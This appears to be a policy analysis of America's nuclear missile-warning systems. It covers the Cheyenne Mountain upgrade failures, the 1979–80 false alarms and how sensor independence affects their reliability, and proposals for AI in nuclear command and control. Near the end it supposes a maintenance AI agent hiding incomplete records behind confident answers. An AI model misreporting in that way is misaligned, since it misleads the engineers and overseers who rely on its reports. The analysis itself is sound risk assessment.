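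The Air Force's caution looks wise in hindsight. The computer industry largely adopted the internet's protocols instead of Open Systems Interconnection, so if the Air Force had converted early, it might have had to convert again. When the designers of an architecture choose the wrong standard, every part built to it has the same problem.

Nobody had the authority to settle such disputes. Several Air Force commands managed integration by consensus, through boards and working groups. In July 1990 the Air Force's inspector general found that no single organisation was responsible for integration. The frame-rate problem fits this finding. GAO had warned in 1988 that several subsystems were being built to handle different amounts of data, and six years later the switch was still too slow for SPADOC 4.

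The Pentagon agreed in 1991 to appoint a single integrator. A year later, the director of command and control systems at U.S. Space Command confirmed to GAO that the subsystems were still being acquired separately.

### The changes of 1993 and 1994

From 1993 the Air Force managed the upgrade by mission instead of by subsystem. It divided the work into four blocks, two for missile warning and one each for air and space, and focused on making everything within each block work together. It also made one director responsible for the programme from development to maintenance.

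In 1994 an internal review group called the Red Team recommended further changes. Under the resulting plan, the Air Force would deliver a basic system in November 1995 and complete three more phases by December 1998. Each phase would have a single yearly delivery of hardware and software, followed by tests of the subsystems and blocks. The last phase would include an end-to-end test of the entire system.

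Testing whole blocks was an improvement because it can expose faults that don't appear when subsystems are tested separately. In April 1994 the Air Force's integration unit listed eight unresolved compatibility problems with major effects, four solved problems whose final cost it did not yet know, and 144 possible problems that needed more analysis.

The Air Force declared the upgrade operational in 1998. By then, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), it was eleven years late, almost $1 billion over its original budget, and short of its original performance expectations. Also in 1998, the Pentagon concluded that some components were poorly integrated and that others were becoming impossible to support because manufacturers had stopped making them. The new management probably helped the Air Force finish, but it came too late to produce a well-integrated system.

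### The successor programme

In 2000 the Air Force hired Lockheed Martin to start again. The programme, the Combatant Commanders' Integrated Command and Control System, was supposed to bring 40 separate systems into a common architecture. The plan matched what GAO had wanted since the 1980s.

This project also went badly. The Air Force had estimated a cost of $467 million through fiscal 2006, but by February 2006 the figure was $707 million. By then it had received an initial air-warning capability and some of the missile-warning capability, but it had completed none of the critical space work and had no date for completing it.

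GAO traced the failure to requirements that kept changing. The Air Force did not settle them until January 2004, more than three years after the start. It also set new cost and schedule goals every year, which reset the measured overrun to zero and postponed unfinished work. One company was now in charge of integration, but the Air Force had cut its own programme office from 200 people to between 15 and 30. The office could not check the contractor's figures, and the contractor sometimes agreed priorities with users without telling the office.

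Poor interoperability had been one of the main faults of Granite Sentry, the old air-warning system. Its replacement arrived in January 2004, and two years later still nobody had tested whether it worked with the programme's other systems.

The delay left SPADOC handling about 400,000 observations of space objects a day, 167 per cent more than it was designed for. To keep up, operators downloaded data from SPADOC, analysed them with a separate tool called CaveNet and typed the results back in by hand. The typing eventually became so burdensome that the Air Force considered asking for an automatic connection.

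The problems also affected other programmes. Air Force Space Command had required all its sensor, satellite and weapon programmes to be able to connect to the new system. One of them, designed to detect attacks on satellites, depended on the space portion that the Air Force had postponed. A delay to a common architecture holds up every programme that depends on it.

### The system today

SPADOC has outlasted two more decades of attempts to replace it. The Air Force launched one replacement in 2009 and cancelled it in 2018. By then it was three years late and $139 million over budget, and had fielded one of its three planned increments. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues* describes this history and the latest attempt, the Advanced Tracking and Launch Analysis System (ATLAS), which software integration problems delayed by nearly three years.

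The Space Force accepted ATLAS for operations in September 2025. Breaking Defense's *Space Force declares ATLAS space domain awareness software operational* (2025) quotes Shannon Pallone, a programme executive officer, as saying ATLAS delivered the key capabilities needed to stop relying on SPADOC. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester reported that ATLAS, as tested, lacked the minimum capability needed to retire SPADOC.

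Both statements could be correct, because the tests took place before the Space Force accepted the system. Ayre reports in *ATLAS* that operators used the system to process more than 120 launches and catalogue more than 1,883 objects in roughly its first six months. But a replacement can do the main job well and still lack some function that another system depends on. The Space Force said in the spring that it planned to retire SPADOC during 2026, but did not specify which requirements ATLAS had yet to meet.

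Less is public about the missile-warning side. In written testimony for the Space Force to the House Armed Services Committee, Schiess listed the Cheyenne Mountain complex among legacy programmes with a backlog of obsolescence problems. Meanwhile, the sensors around it are changing. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported in October that the service had retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepared to field a new warning network. Each such change requires the older computers at the centre of the system to accept data from a new source.

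### How much an overall architecture would help

An architecture would probably have prevented several of the failures at Cheyenne Mountain. A plan can specify message rates, expected workloads and rules for portable software in advance, and a reviewer could have found the difference between 30 frames and three by comparing two pages. It is less certain that an architecture would have prevented the discarded confirmations. They arose between the new computers and existing sensor sites, so an architecture for the mountain alone might have missed them.

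Central direction can also go wrong. Before the upgrade, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had directed NORAD to use a standard type of military computer. GAO attributed the resulting problems mainly to poor planning and management and to trying to "force-fit" users' needs to particular equipment. It recommended that the Pentagon exempt NORAD from using the standard computers but require its systems to remain able to connect to them. The owners of different systems can choose different machines if they agree on what passes between them, and that agreement can remain in place when the machines at either end are replaced.

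The successor programme shows that even a sensible architecture needs stable requirements and an office with enough staff to enforce it. Those conditions should have been easier to meet at Cheyenne Mountain than across NC3, since one service bought all five original subsystems, mostly for one site, while NC3 has many buyers and sites.

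## How are many sensor reports turned into one attack warning?

Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA), the network around the Cheyenne Mountain computers, covers attacks on North America and on American assets and allies. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also receives data from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. A military unit with a round-the-clock operations centre combines the space and ground data and controls changes to the network. U.S. Space Forces - Space's *Missile Warning Center* values the network at $1.8 billion.

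A 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which may since have been replaced, required attack warning to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, according to the Nautilus Institute's analysis. Timeliness and clarity conflict because the evidence that removes ambiguity takes time to arrive.

### From a heat signal to a conference call

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the most detailed public description of the process. The steps still happen in the same order, though most of the equipment has changed since then.

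Detection usually begins when an infrared satellite picks up a heat signal, which the system compares with signals from earlier missile launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, and the system has to be sensitive enough to pick up many of these because it must not miss a real launch.

Each sensor site then reports to the warning centre. NSSA's *Command and Control (C2) and Data Handling*, a Pentagon description from the late 1990s, lists two kinds of message, discrete and summary. Presumably a discrete message describes one event and a summary gives totals. Both are processed reports, so anyone at the centre who wants to know why a radar reported a missile has to ask the site.

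Software at the centre correlates the reports by working out which ones describe the same object. If a satellite reports four launches and a radar later tracks four objects, the software has to match the two sets of reports and count four missiles, not eight. If it fails to match them, the raid looks twice as large as it is. If it wrongly treats a confirming report as a duplicate, as could happen during the Cheyenne Mountain upgrade, that evidence is lost.

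People then assess the sensor reports. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the Cold War routine, in which NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference call. In the incidents that the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) covers, NORAD gave the conference a "system confidence", apparently meaning how far people could trust the report itself, and a judgement on whether North America was under attack. Officers expressed confidence in words such as "medium" or "high" rather than as a calculated probability.

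In 1980 there were three levels of conference. A missile display conference brought together duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order early steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

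Hart and Goldwater's figures show how strongly this process filtered the reports. From January 1979 through June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. Two of the four involved real objects, a decaying rocket body and a Soviet training launch, and the other two began inside NORAD's computers.

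### Dual phenomenology

Dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a warning with two independent sensors that use different physics, is useful because what causes a false reading in one sensor seldom causes one in the other. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes the incident. The moon would not have registered as a rocket motor on an infrared satellite. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false satellite warning, as it did in the Soviet Union in 1983, but it would not produce a radar echo. Two radars of the same type would protect against one breaking down, but the moon might cause false readings in both.

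Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. This rule more plausibly applies to a confident assessment of attack than to every response. Conferences often began with a single satellite detection, and in 1980 SAC told bomber crews to start their engines before anyone had confirmed the warning.

According to the National Security Archive, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning of a Soviet missile attack and the northern radars gave about 15, so waiting for the radars to confirm the satellite warning used up 10 to 15 minutes. Missiles from submarines close to the coast left much less time.

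A second sensor also cannot reveal what a launch is for. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A satellite and a radar could both have detected that missile correctly even though there was no attack.

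### How much a second sensor adds

Bayes' rule gives the value of a second alarm. In its simplest form, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the alarm, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence during an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it without one.

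The following numbers are invented. Suppose the prior chance of an attack is one in a million. Each sensor detects a real attack with probability 0.99 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.0001. The likelihood ratio for one alarm is 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900. Multiplying this by prior odds of about 0.000001 gives posterior odds of 0.0099, so the chance of an attack is about 1 per cent. Even with a sensor this good, nearly all alarms are false because attacks are so rare.

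If a second sensor also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the likelihood ratios multiply, giving 9,900 × 9,900, or about 98 million. The posterior odds are then about 98 to 1, and the chance of an attack is about 99 per cent.

The result changes if the sensors can share a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that makes several apparently independent sources wrong together. Suppose such a fault triggers both alarms with probability 0.00001, which makes it ten times rarer than a false alarm from either sensor. Two independent false alarms coincide with a probability of only 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million, so the shared fault is a thousand times more likely. The likelihood ratio for two alarms falls to about 98,000 and the chance of an attack to about 9 per cent.

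| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9,900 | About 1% |
| Two alarms, independent | About 98 million | About 99% |
| Two alarms, with a possible shared fault | About 98,000 | About 9% |
| Three alarms, all open to the same shared fault | About 97,000 | About 9% |
| One alarm while an independent, working sensor stays silent | About 99 | About 0.01% |

A third sensor that is open to the same fault adds nothing, and better sensors hardly help. If engineers made each sensor ten times less prone to false alarms but left the shared fault alone, two alarms would still mean only a 9 per cent chance of attack. If they made the shared fault ten times rarer, the chance would rise to about 49 per cent. In this calculation, the independence of the sensors therefore matters much more than their individual quality.

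The chance officers assign to an attack before any alarm also matters. In a severe crisis, they might reasonably put it at one in a thousand. A single alarm, with the same signal from the same sensor, would then raise it to 91 per cent.

Real warning systems are more complicated, because an alarm comes with numbers, directions and times that also count as evidence, and nobody can measure the prior chance of nuclear war. Still, NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show the same pattern. In both cases, the false data came from equipment that many sensors shared, and no sensor was at fault.

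### November 1979: a test in the live system

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's warning display showed a mass missile attack. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, wrote to President Carter that a simulated attack, intended for testing, had entered the live missile-warning system, which automatically passed the warning to other command centres (explanation forwarded in Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later National Security Archive publication, and Brown wrote that more than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines.

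The simulation was hard to recognise because its designers had meant it to resemble a real attack. Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* that it included artificial launch messages from both satellites and radars. NORAD's display therefore appeared to show the same attack detected by two types of sensor that work on different physical principles.

The officers found the error because SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, without it passing through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers there saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and reporting no missiles. NORAD's staff began to notice the same inconsistencies at about that time. In the worked example, each working sensor that detects no missiles cuts the odds of an attack about a hundredfold.

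Brown said it took less than six minutes to reach a firm conclusion. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because that figure includes the time until NORAD's formal assessment. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The declassified papers indicate that nobody notified the president at the time, although Smith writes that command centres did.

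Nobody established exactly how the simulation got into the live system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's commentary, this is incorrect, and the output of test software somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure, and engineers could not reproduce it.

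NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility in Colorado Springs for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). This was a sensible solution because test data cannot leak into a live computer from a test computer that is not connected to it, whatever the exact cause of the false alarm.

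In November 1979 Brown told Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. That rule alone was not enough, and in March 1980, before the new facility was ready, test data passed as real on two consecutive days. On 5 March a computer at a new radar site matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recorded that before the second test NORAD had told all users 72 hours ahead and opened a voice line, so everyone recognised the mistake at once.

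### June 1980: a failed component

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. Within two minutes SAC had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the rest of the sequence. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, apparently reported by the northern warning radars. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already. NORAD's screen showed nothing throughout.

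Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the command posts were seeing different things when they should have been receiving the same warning.

The cause was a device that put NORAD's results into messages and sent them to the other command posts. NORAD checked that the lines worked by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the missile counts. Investigators concluded that a faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. A 000 could become 002 or 200, and each command post could receive a different error. The message format contributed as much to the failure as the chip, because a single wrong digit was enough to turn a test message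 into an attack warning.

NORAD could not detect the problem because its display received data by another route, and nobody there could see what the device was sending out. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD and learned that it had no sign of an attack.

NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. A software trap that programmers had installed for this error did not work, and bomber crews started their engines again. The suspected chip did not fail in later tests. It is still the most likely cause, since several investigations examined it and the errors came from the device that contained it.

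The changes that followed dealt with the message, the route and the response:

- NORAD replaced the imitation warnings with ordinary test messages and added checks that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it.
- NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to others, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out.
- Until engineers could verify the repairs, NORAD used a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software.
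- The command posts kept a voice line open so that they could compare what they saw.
- SAC would no longer alert its bombers on one display alone. According to Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper, it would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence or until data arrived directly from the sensors.

### How reassuring the record is

In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Brown told Carter that automated warning would sometimes mislead but that people would catch the errors before anyone did anything irreversible, as they had in both episodes. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war.

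The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thought this too optimistic. If a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, officers might have gone further. The calculation above supports him, because a crisis raises the prior odds of an attack and at least one sensor would have detected a real test launch. In 1979 and 1980, the officers were assessing the alarms in peacetime, and their sensor displays were empty.

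We can also infer little from the officers' success about whether they would miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion at the command posts after everyone had agreed that the data were false, and asked whether the staff could have recognised a real attack that began during it. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

Even the response to an error could cause further action. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling such a conference was also the signal for Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

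### Where independence disappears

The satellites and radars were independent of each other in 1980, but their reports stopped being independent when they passed through the same device. A single chip could then produce both a false report of submarine missiles and a false radar report of intercontinental ones. Checking whether two warnings are independent therefore requires tracing each one from the sensor to the screen.

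In 1980 the paths were only partly separate. The satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data directly to all four command posts. The other radars, including those that would have been first to track intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union, sent data only to NORAD. For these radars, SAC and the Pentagon had no display of their own to compare with NORAD's. GAO called the communications segment the most critical part of NORAD's computer system because it controlled all the communications.

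If two sites use the same program to filter their signals, one programming error can produce the same false track at both, just as a fault in a shared wire can. Procedures can also link sensors. If operators use a satellite report to decide where to point a radar, and then accept a weaker echo there than they would elsewhere, the radar's confirmation partly depends on the satellite.

Shared equipment can cause a missed attack as well as a false alarm. In the worked example, two independent sensors would both miss the same attack once in ten thousand times. If they also share a power supply that fails once in a thousand times, the chance that neither reports the attack rises to about eleven in ten thousand. Power was a concern at Cheyenne Mountain. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) noted that the command centre would not have an uninterruptible supply until that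 November, more than five years after the false alarms.

The present system also brings many sources together. In its fiscal 2021 budget documents, the U.S. Air Force described the Combatant Commanders' Integrated Command and Control System as connecting sensors to their users and processing air and missile warnings. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, asked industry in a notice how to add more advanced fusion to that system as it takes in data from missile defence, intelligence and regional forces. More sources should help, but some may repeat others, as when an intelligence report is based on a satellite's detection.

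### An AI layer as a shared point

An AI layer that read every source could introduce the same error into otherwise independent reports. It could misinterpret unusual infrared and radar data in the same way and present the two reports as agreeing. In the worked example, two alarms would still mean a 90 per cent chance of attack only if the model made such errors less than about once in ten million times. A separate model for each sensor would help only if the models failed in different ways, which they might not if developers trained them all on the same simulated attacks.

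Conventional correlation software is already a shared point of failure, and AI could make some common faults easier to find. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using AI to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate broken equipment. Such a program might have noticed in 1980 that warning displays showed 220 missiles whose launch no sensor had detected.

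But an AI layer would weaken two of the protections that worked in 1980 or were introduced after that year's errors. NORAD could check its messages by comparing them with the input data, because the two were supposed to match. A summary necessarily differs from its sources, so no simple comparison can show that it is correct. The 1980 errors were also easy to recognise because they made no sense and differed between command posts. A language model might turn faulty data into a coherent account and send the same account to everyone, which would look more like the realistic simulation of 1979.

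The best precaution is to keep a path from the sensors to the command posts that bypasses the shared processing, since such a path exposed both false alarms. For an AI layer, this would mean keeping direct sensor displays and voice lines to the sites, with crews who still know how to use them. It would require money and staff and give up some of the simplicity that makes a single combined picture attractive, but it would let crews check the AI's summary without relying on the same AI.

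Hart and Goldwater recommended that one commander judge whether the country is under attack and another be responsible for the response. NORAD and STRATCOM still divide the work this way. If both commanders relied on the same AI-written account of the situation, an error in it could mislead them both.

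## What is AI meant to do with the data, and what exists so far?

American officers have asked for AI to help with several separate jobs in nuclear command, control and communications. The broader idea that AI could "collate, interpret, and present" the outputs of hundreds of systems comes from a journalist's summary of their remarks.

### Where the proposal comes from

In autumn 2024, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article quoted General Anthony Cotton of STRATCOM, who had told an intelligence conference that AI would "enhance our decision-making capabilities". It also quoted Chris Adams of Northrop Grumman, who had explained on a podcast why NC3 is difficult to replace. He said the real challenge was its many pieces, "hundreds of individual systems" modernised over a long period. None of his quoted remarks concerns AI. The reporter added, without attributing the claim to either man, that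 putting AI into some of those systems might make them faster and help people make sense of the information.

TechSpot retold the story the following month. It put the sentence about collating, interpreting and presenting directly after Adams's quotation, again without attribution, and applied it to all the data the systems collect. A reader could easily take the sentence for Adams's own view, but his only reported advice about new equipment was to introduce it incrementally and carefully, so as not to leave vulnerabilities.

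Northrop Grumman would gain from more spending on modernisation, but GAO, which sells nothing, has described much the same difficulty since the 1980s.

The journalist's sentence is close to what Cotton wanted. Cotton told the same conference that STRATCOM was developing decision-support tools that would process "vast amounts of data" for its leaders. But he did not ask for one AI to read all of the systems, and a decision-support tool might need only a few dozen of them. The number matters because each extra source needs another interface and another agreement with its owner.

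### What the officers want, and what worries them

Cotton gave more detail at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in November 2024. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes him as wanting to save terabytes of data that would otherwise "hit the floor", get through intelligence products faster and know the status of his forces. Once a president had told him the goal, he wanted to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Two hours is too long once missiles are in flight, so he was presumably thinking of a slower crisis, or of new options in a fast one.

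On a panel that TWZ attended in March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman, who directs plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, called speed "probably the most critical thing". He wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of a hundred paths an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command suggested using AI to predict faults, plan upgrades and spot trends in cyber threats from past data.

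Neuman also said that corrupted data was a risk, because if the data going into an AI were wrong, nobody could tell whether the output was right. He said a human therefore had to stay in the loop to check it. This is a weak safeguard for the job he had just described, because although people can check that an order is genuine, they can't check the choice of a path if, as he said, they have no way of knowing which paths are safe. For warning data, they would need something to compare the AI's output with, such as the direct sensor displays that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

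Cotton asked for research into three other dangers: "cascading effects of AI models", unexpected behaviour, and the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions. A cascade would presumably begin when one model's mistake became another model's input. Indirect integration probably means AI influences a nuclear decision through a system that is not formally part of NC3. Indirect integration may be the most pressing of the three because the military's largest AI systems are outside NC3.

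All these officers said that a human would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their plans for AI were still at an early stage. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress, which calls for data scientists and for computing platforms that work at several levels of secrecy. The statement also mentions opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" machine learning in the nuclear architecture, which suggests that STRATCOM had adopted little of it by then.

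### Six different tasks

The table lists six tasks that the officers want AI to do or that the military already has projects for, starting with the one furthest from a launch decision. An error could do much more harm in some of these tasks than in others.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Place relative to a launch decision | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance | Repair records, design drawings, equipment readings | A forecast of which part will fail, and when | Far away, usually by weeks or months | Discussed for NC3; a related data tool requested for Minuteman III |
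| Summarising force status | Reports on missiles, submarines, bombers and crews | A list of the forces that are ready | Before planning, because it limits the options | Discussed |
| Detecting objects | Infrared or radar signals | A possible missile or aircraft | At the start of warning, with several checks still to come | Rule-based software in service for missiles; machine learning in service for aircraft |
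| Correlating reports | Reports from many sensors | One count and one track for each object | Just before NORAD judges whether an attack is under way | Machine learning in service for air defence; requested for missiles |
| Preparing options | Force status, possible targets, the president's aims | A short list of possible actions | Immediately before the president chooses | Decision-support tools in development, according to Cotton |
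| Routing messages | The condition of each communications link | A path for the order | After the decision | Discussed |

Using AI to prepare options deserves the most caution, even though people would review the list. The president would see any bad option on it and his advisers could object, but they would find it much harder to notice that the software had left out a good one, especially with only minutes to look.

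Routing happens after a decision is made, so it can't cause a mistaken one, but it affects the "always" half of always/never. If the software sent an order over a broken link, a missile crew might never receive it. Sending copies over several links would reduce this risk, and the military could do that without AI.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), Sylvia Mishra says AI is most likely to be used for warning, decision support and "adaptive targeting", the rapid updating of target lists. She expects these three uses to carry the most risk. She also says AI is already used in sensors and early-warning components that feed NC3.

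Whether she is right depends on what counts as AI. In their primer, Mishra and Reiner write that early-warning systems use "rule-based AI" to identify launches and trajectories before people validate them. By that definition, warning systems have used AI for decades, but such software is little evidence of how well machine learning would combine the systems' outputs. Their only example of an American warning system that uses machine learning is NORAD's Pathfinder.

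### Pathfinder: machine learning on old radars

Pathfinder began as a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. In September 2019 the unit hired two companies, Kinetica and Raven Black, to build a prototype that would classify objects in the air and predict threats, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Host reports in *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* that the Air Force later gave Kinetica a five-year contract worth up to $100 million.

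The software combines raw radar data and applies machine learning to find information that the older radars had collected but nobody had used, presumably including weak echoes that normal processing would filter out. A missile-warning centre that receives raw data, rather than only processed reports, can re-examine what a sensor recorded, but it has far more to process.

By 2021 NORAD was using Pathfinder in its regular work. General Glen VanHerck, then its commander, said in Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) that the regional air-defence sectors had previously relied on phone calls to pass data. The same article gives a figure of more than 300 sensors. BigDATAwire's *Preventing the Next 9/11 Goal of NORAD's New Streaming Data Warehouse* (2021) gives about 1,000 sources and five billion new database entries a day. The count of sources may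 be higher because it includes feeds that are not sensors in the ordinary sense, such as the signals aircraft send to identify themselves.

Five billion entries a day is 12,500 times the 400,000 daily observations that overloaded the SPADOC computers at Cheyenne Mountain. The two kinds of data differ, but computing capacity is probably no longer the obstacle it was in the 1990s.

NORAD said that Pathfinder found more potential threats and sped up decisions. The benefit depends on how many of the additional detections are real threats, because operators would have to spend the saved time ruling out any that are harmless aircraft or flocks of birds.

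According to BigDATAwire, Pathfinder mainly identifies objects in American airspace, and its main source is unclassified radar data from the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages civilian air traffic. Those radars are meant to track aircraft, not to detect ballistic missiles coming over the Arctic. Mishra and Reiner present Pathfinder as an improvement to the data that NORAD uses to detect incoming nuclear weapons, which is true only in the limited sense that bombers and cruise missiles can carry them and NORAD warns of air attack as well as missile attack. Pathfinder is therefore only marginally part of NC3. It shows that machine learning can combine data from old sensors in daily use, but it constantly processes data on real aircraft, and a missile-warning system would have no comparable data on real attacks.

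### The 2026 request on missile and space threats

In September 2026 the same Pentagon unit, the Defense Innovation Unit, asked companies for software that would do a similar job for missiles and objects in space. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the project as a response to the confusion of missile defence, in which operators must track fast objects with little time and unclear data. The software, called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, would combine radar and other sensor feeds, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. The unit says existing tools have difficulty telling closely spaced objects apart.

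The request sensibly requires each output to come with a confidence score, an explanation and a record of its provenance, and requires companies to give the government enough documentation to evaluate their models and training data. A provenance record might have kept confirmations from being discarded at Cheyenne Mountain.

New data must appear on the screen within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two. The software must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, but also cope with bursts of about five gigabytes a minute, roughly 170 to 250 times as much. Specifying these loads is a better way to buy such a system than the Air Force's approach in the 1980s, when builders planned for different workloads. But even if the system is fast enough during a burst, it may be less accurate, because a burst probably means that something unusual is happening.

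The software would provide displays for people and a direct data connection to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". The request allows for alerts that an analyst reviews, alerts that a person only supervises, and fully automatic alerts. Automation is easy to justify in missile defence, where an interceptor may have to launch within a minute or two and wasting one on a false alarm is acceptable. It is much harder to justify in nuclear warning, where people confirm each report by voice.

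The Defense Innovation Unit's request does not mention NC3, so the project is not formally part of NC3. But missile defence and NC3 share some radars, and a missile-warning centre also needs a single, correct count of incoming objects. The contract rules would also make it easy for other organisations to adopt the software. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a larger production contract without another competition, and several of its organisations can then use that contract. Someone would need to test the software again before it moved from missile defence to nuclear warning, because a rate of false alarms that is tolerable in one may not be in the other.

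Companies had until 24 September to reply, so by December the project could hardly have gone beyond choosing a supplier or starting a prototype.

### The Minuteman III request

The public project that most resembles an AI layer over old systems is for maintaining missiles, not for warning. On 24 July 2026 the Air Force asked industry about an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps with other software, to manage data on the Minuteman III missile. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* reports that the missile programme keeps its data in "approximately 60 disparate and disconnected systems", from shared networks to local hard drives. Nobody can manage them all centrally, and staff have to gather information by hand to judge when a part will need replacing.

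The agent would create one interface to all these sources, including design drawings and maintenance records. It would collect the data in nearly real time and display them. It would have to reduce the manual work by a "measurable amount", which the Air Force would negotiate with the contractor. The first phase would cover only sensitive but unclassified information, though the Air Force might later add material classified as secret. The Air Force proposes no role for the agent in launching or operating the missiles.

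The Air Force wrote that its earlier attempts to bring the missile's data together failed "due to a range of challenges". It did not name them, which makes the new plan hard to judge. If the attempts failed because the records were in incompatible formats, AI could help a good deal, since current models can read drawings and free text that older software could not. If they failed because offices would not share their data, or because the records were incomplete, an agent would have the same problem and might hide it by giving a confident answer based on incomplete records.

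A target of hours saved also would not reveal this problem, because staff could save a lot of time with an agent that was often wrong, at least until a part failed. The Air Force would also need a target for accuracy, which it could set by having experienced engineers answer a sample of the same questions by hand.

Breaking Defense gave the deadline for replies as 10 August, but a copy of the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* lists 8 October. The Air Force may have extended the deadline, or someone may have swapped the day and the month. The RFI is only market research, with no funding or promise of a contract.

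No contract for the agent had become public by early December 2026. On 1 December, *Amentum wins up to $5.24bn US Air Force ICBM support contract* (Singsit, 2026) reported a large award for engineering and integration across the Air Force's intercontinental missile programmes. This work might eventually include a data tool, but nothing public connects the award to the July request.

The Air Force is also paying for a second tool to monitor the same missiles. Shortly before the July request, the Pentagon awarded $31 million to Air, formerly called Govini. The company's platform will look for gaps and risks in the missiles' supply chain, according to Bennet (2026), in *Air Wins DOW Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight*. A forecast that a part will soon fail is much more useful if the Air Force also knows that the part's only manufacturer has closed. Breaking Defense found it unclear how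 the two tools would work together, so the Air Force may end up with two separate views of the missiles that someone has to combine.

Maintaining the forces is part of "force management", one of the five official NC3 functions, but the missile's drawings and repair records are not a warning or command system. A closer match is the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication (NC3) Classified Maintenance Information System (CMIS)* (2025), a request published a year earlier for software to hold classified maintenance records on NC3 equipment. The public summary does not mention AI, but Colonel Rose's idea of predicting faults depends on having such records in one place, so this database may be a necessary first step.

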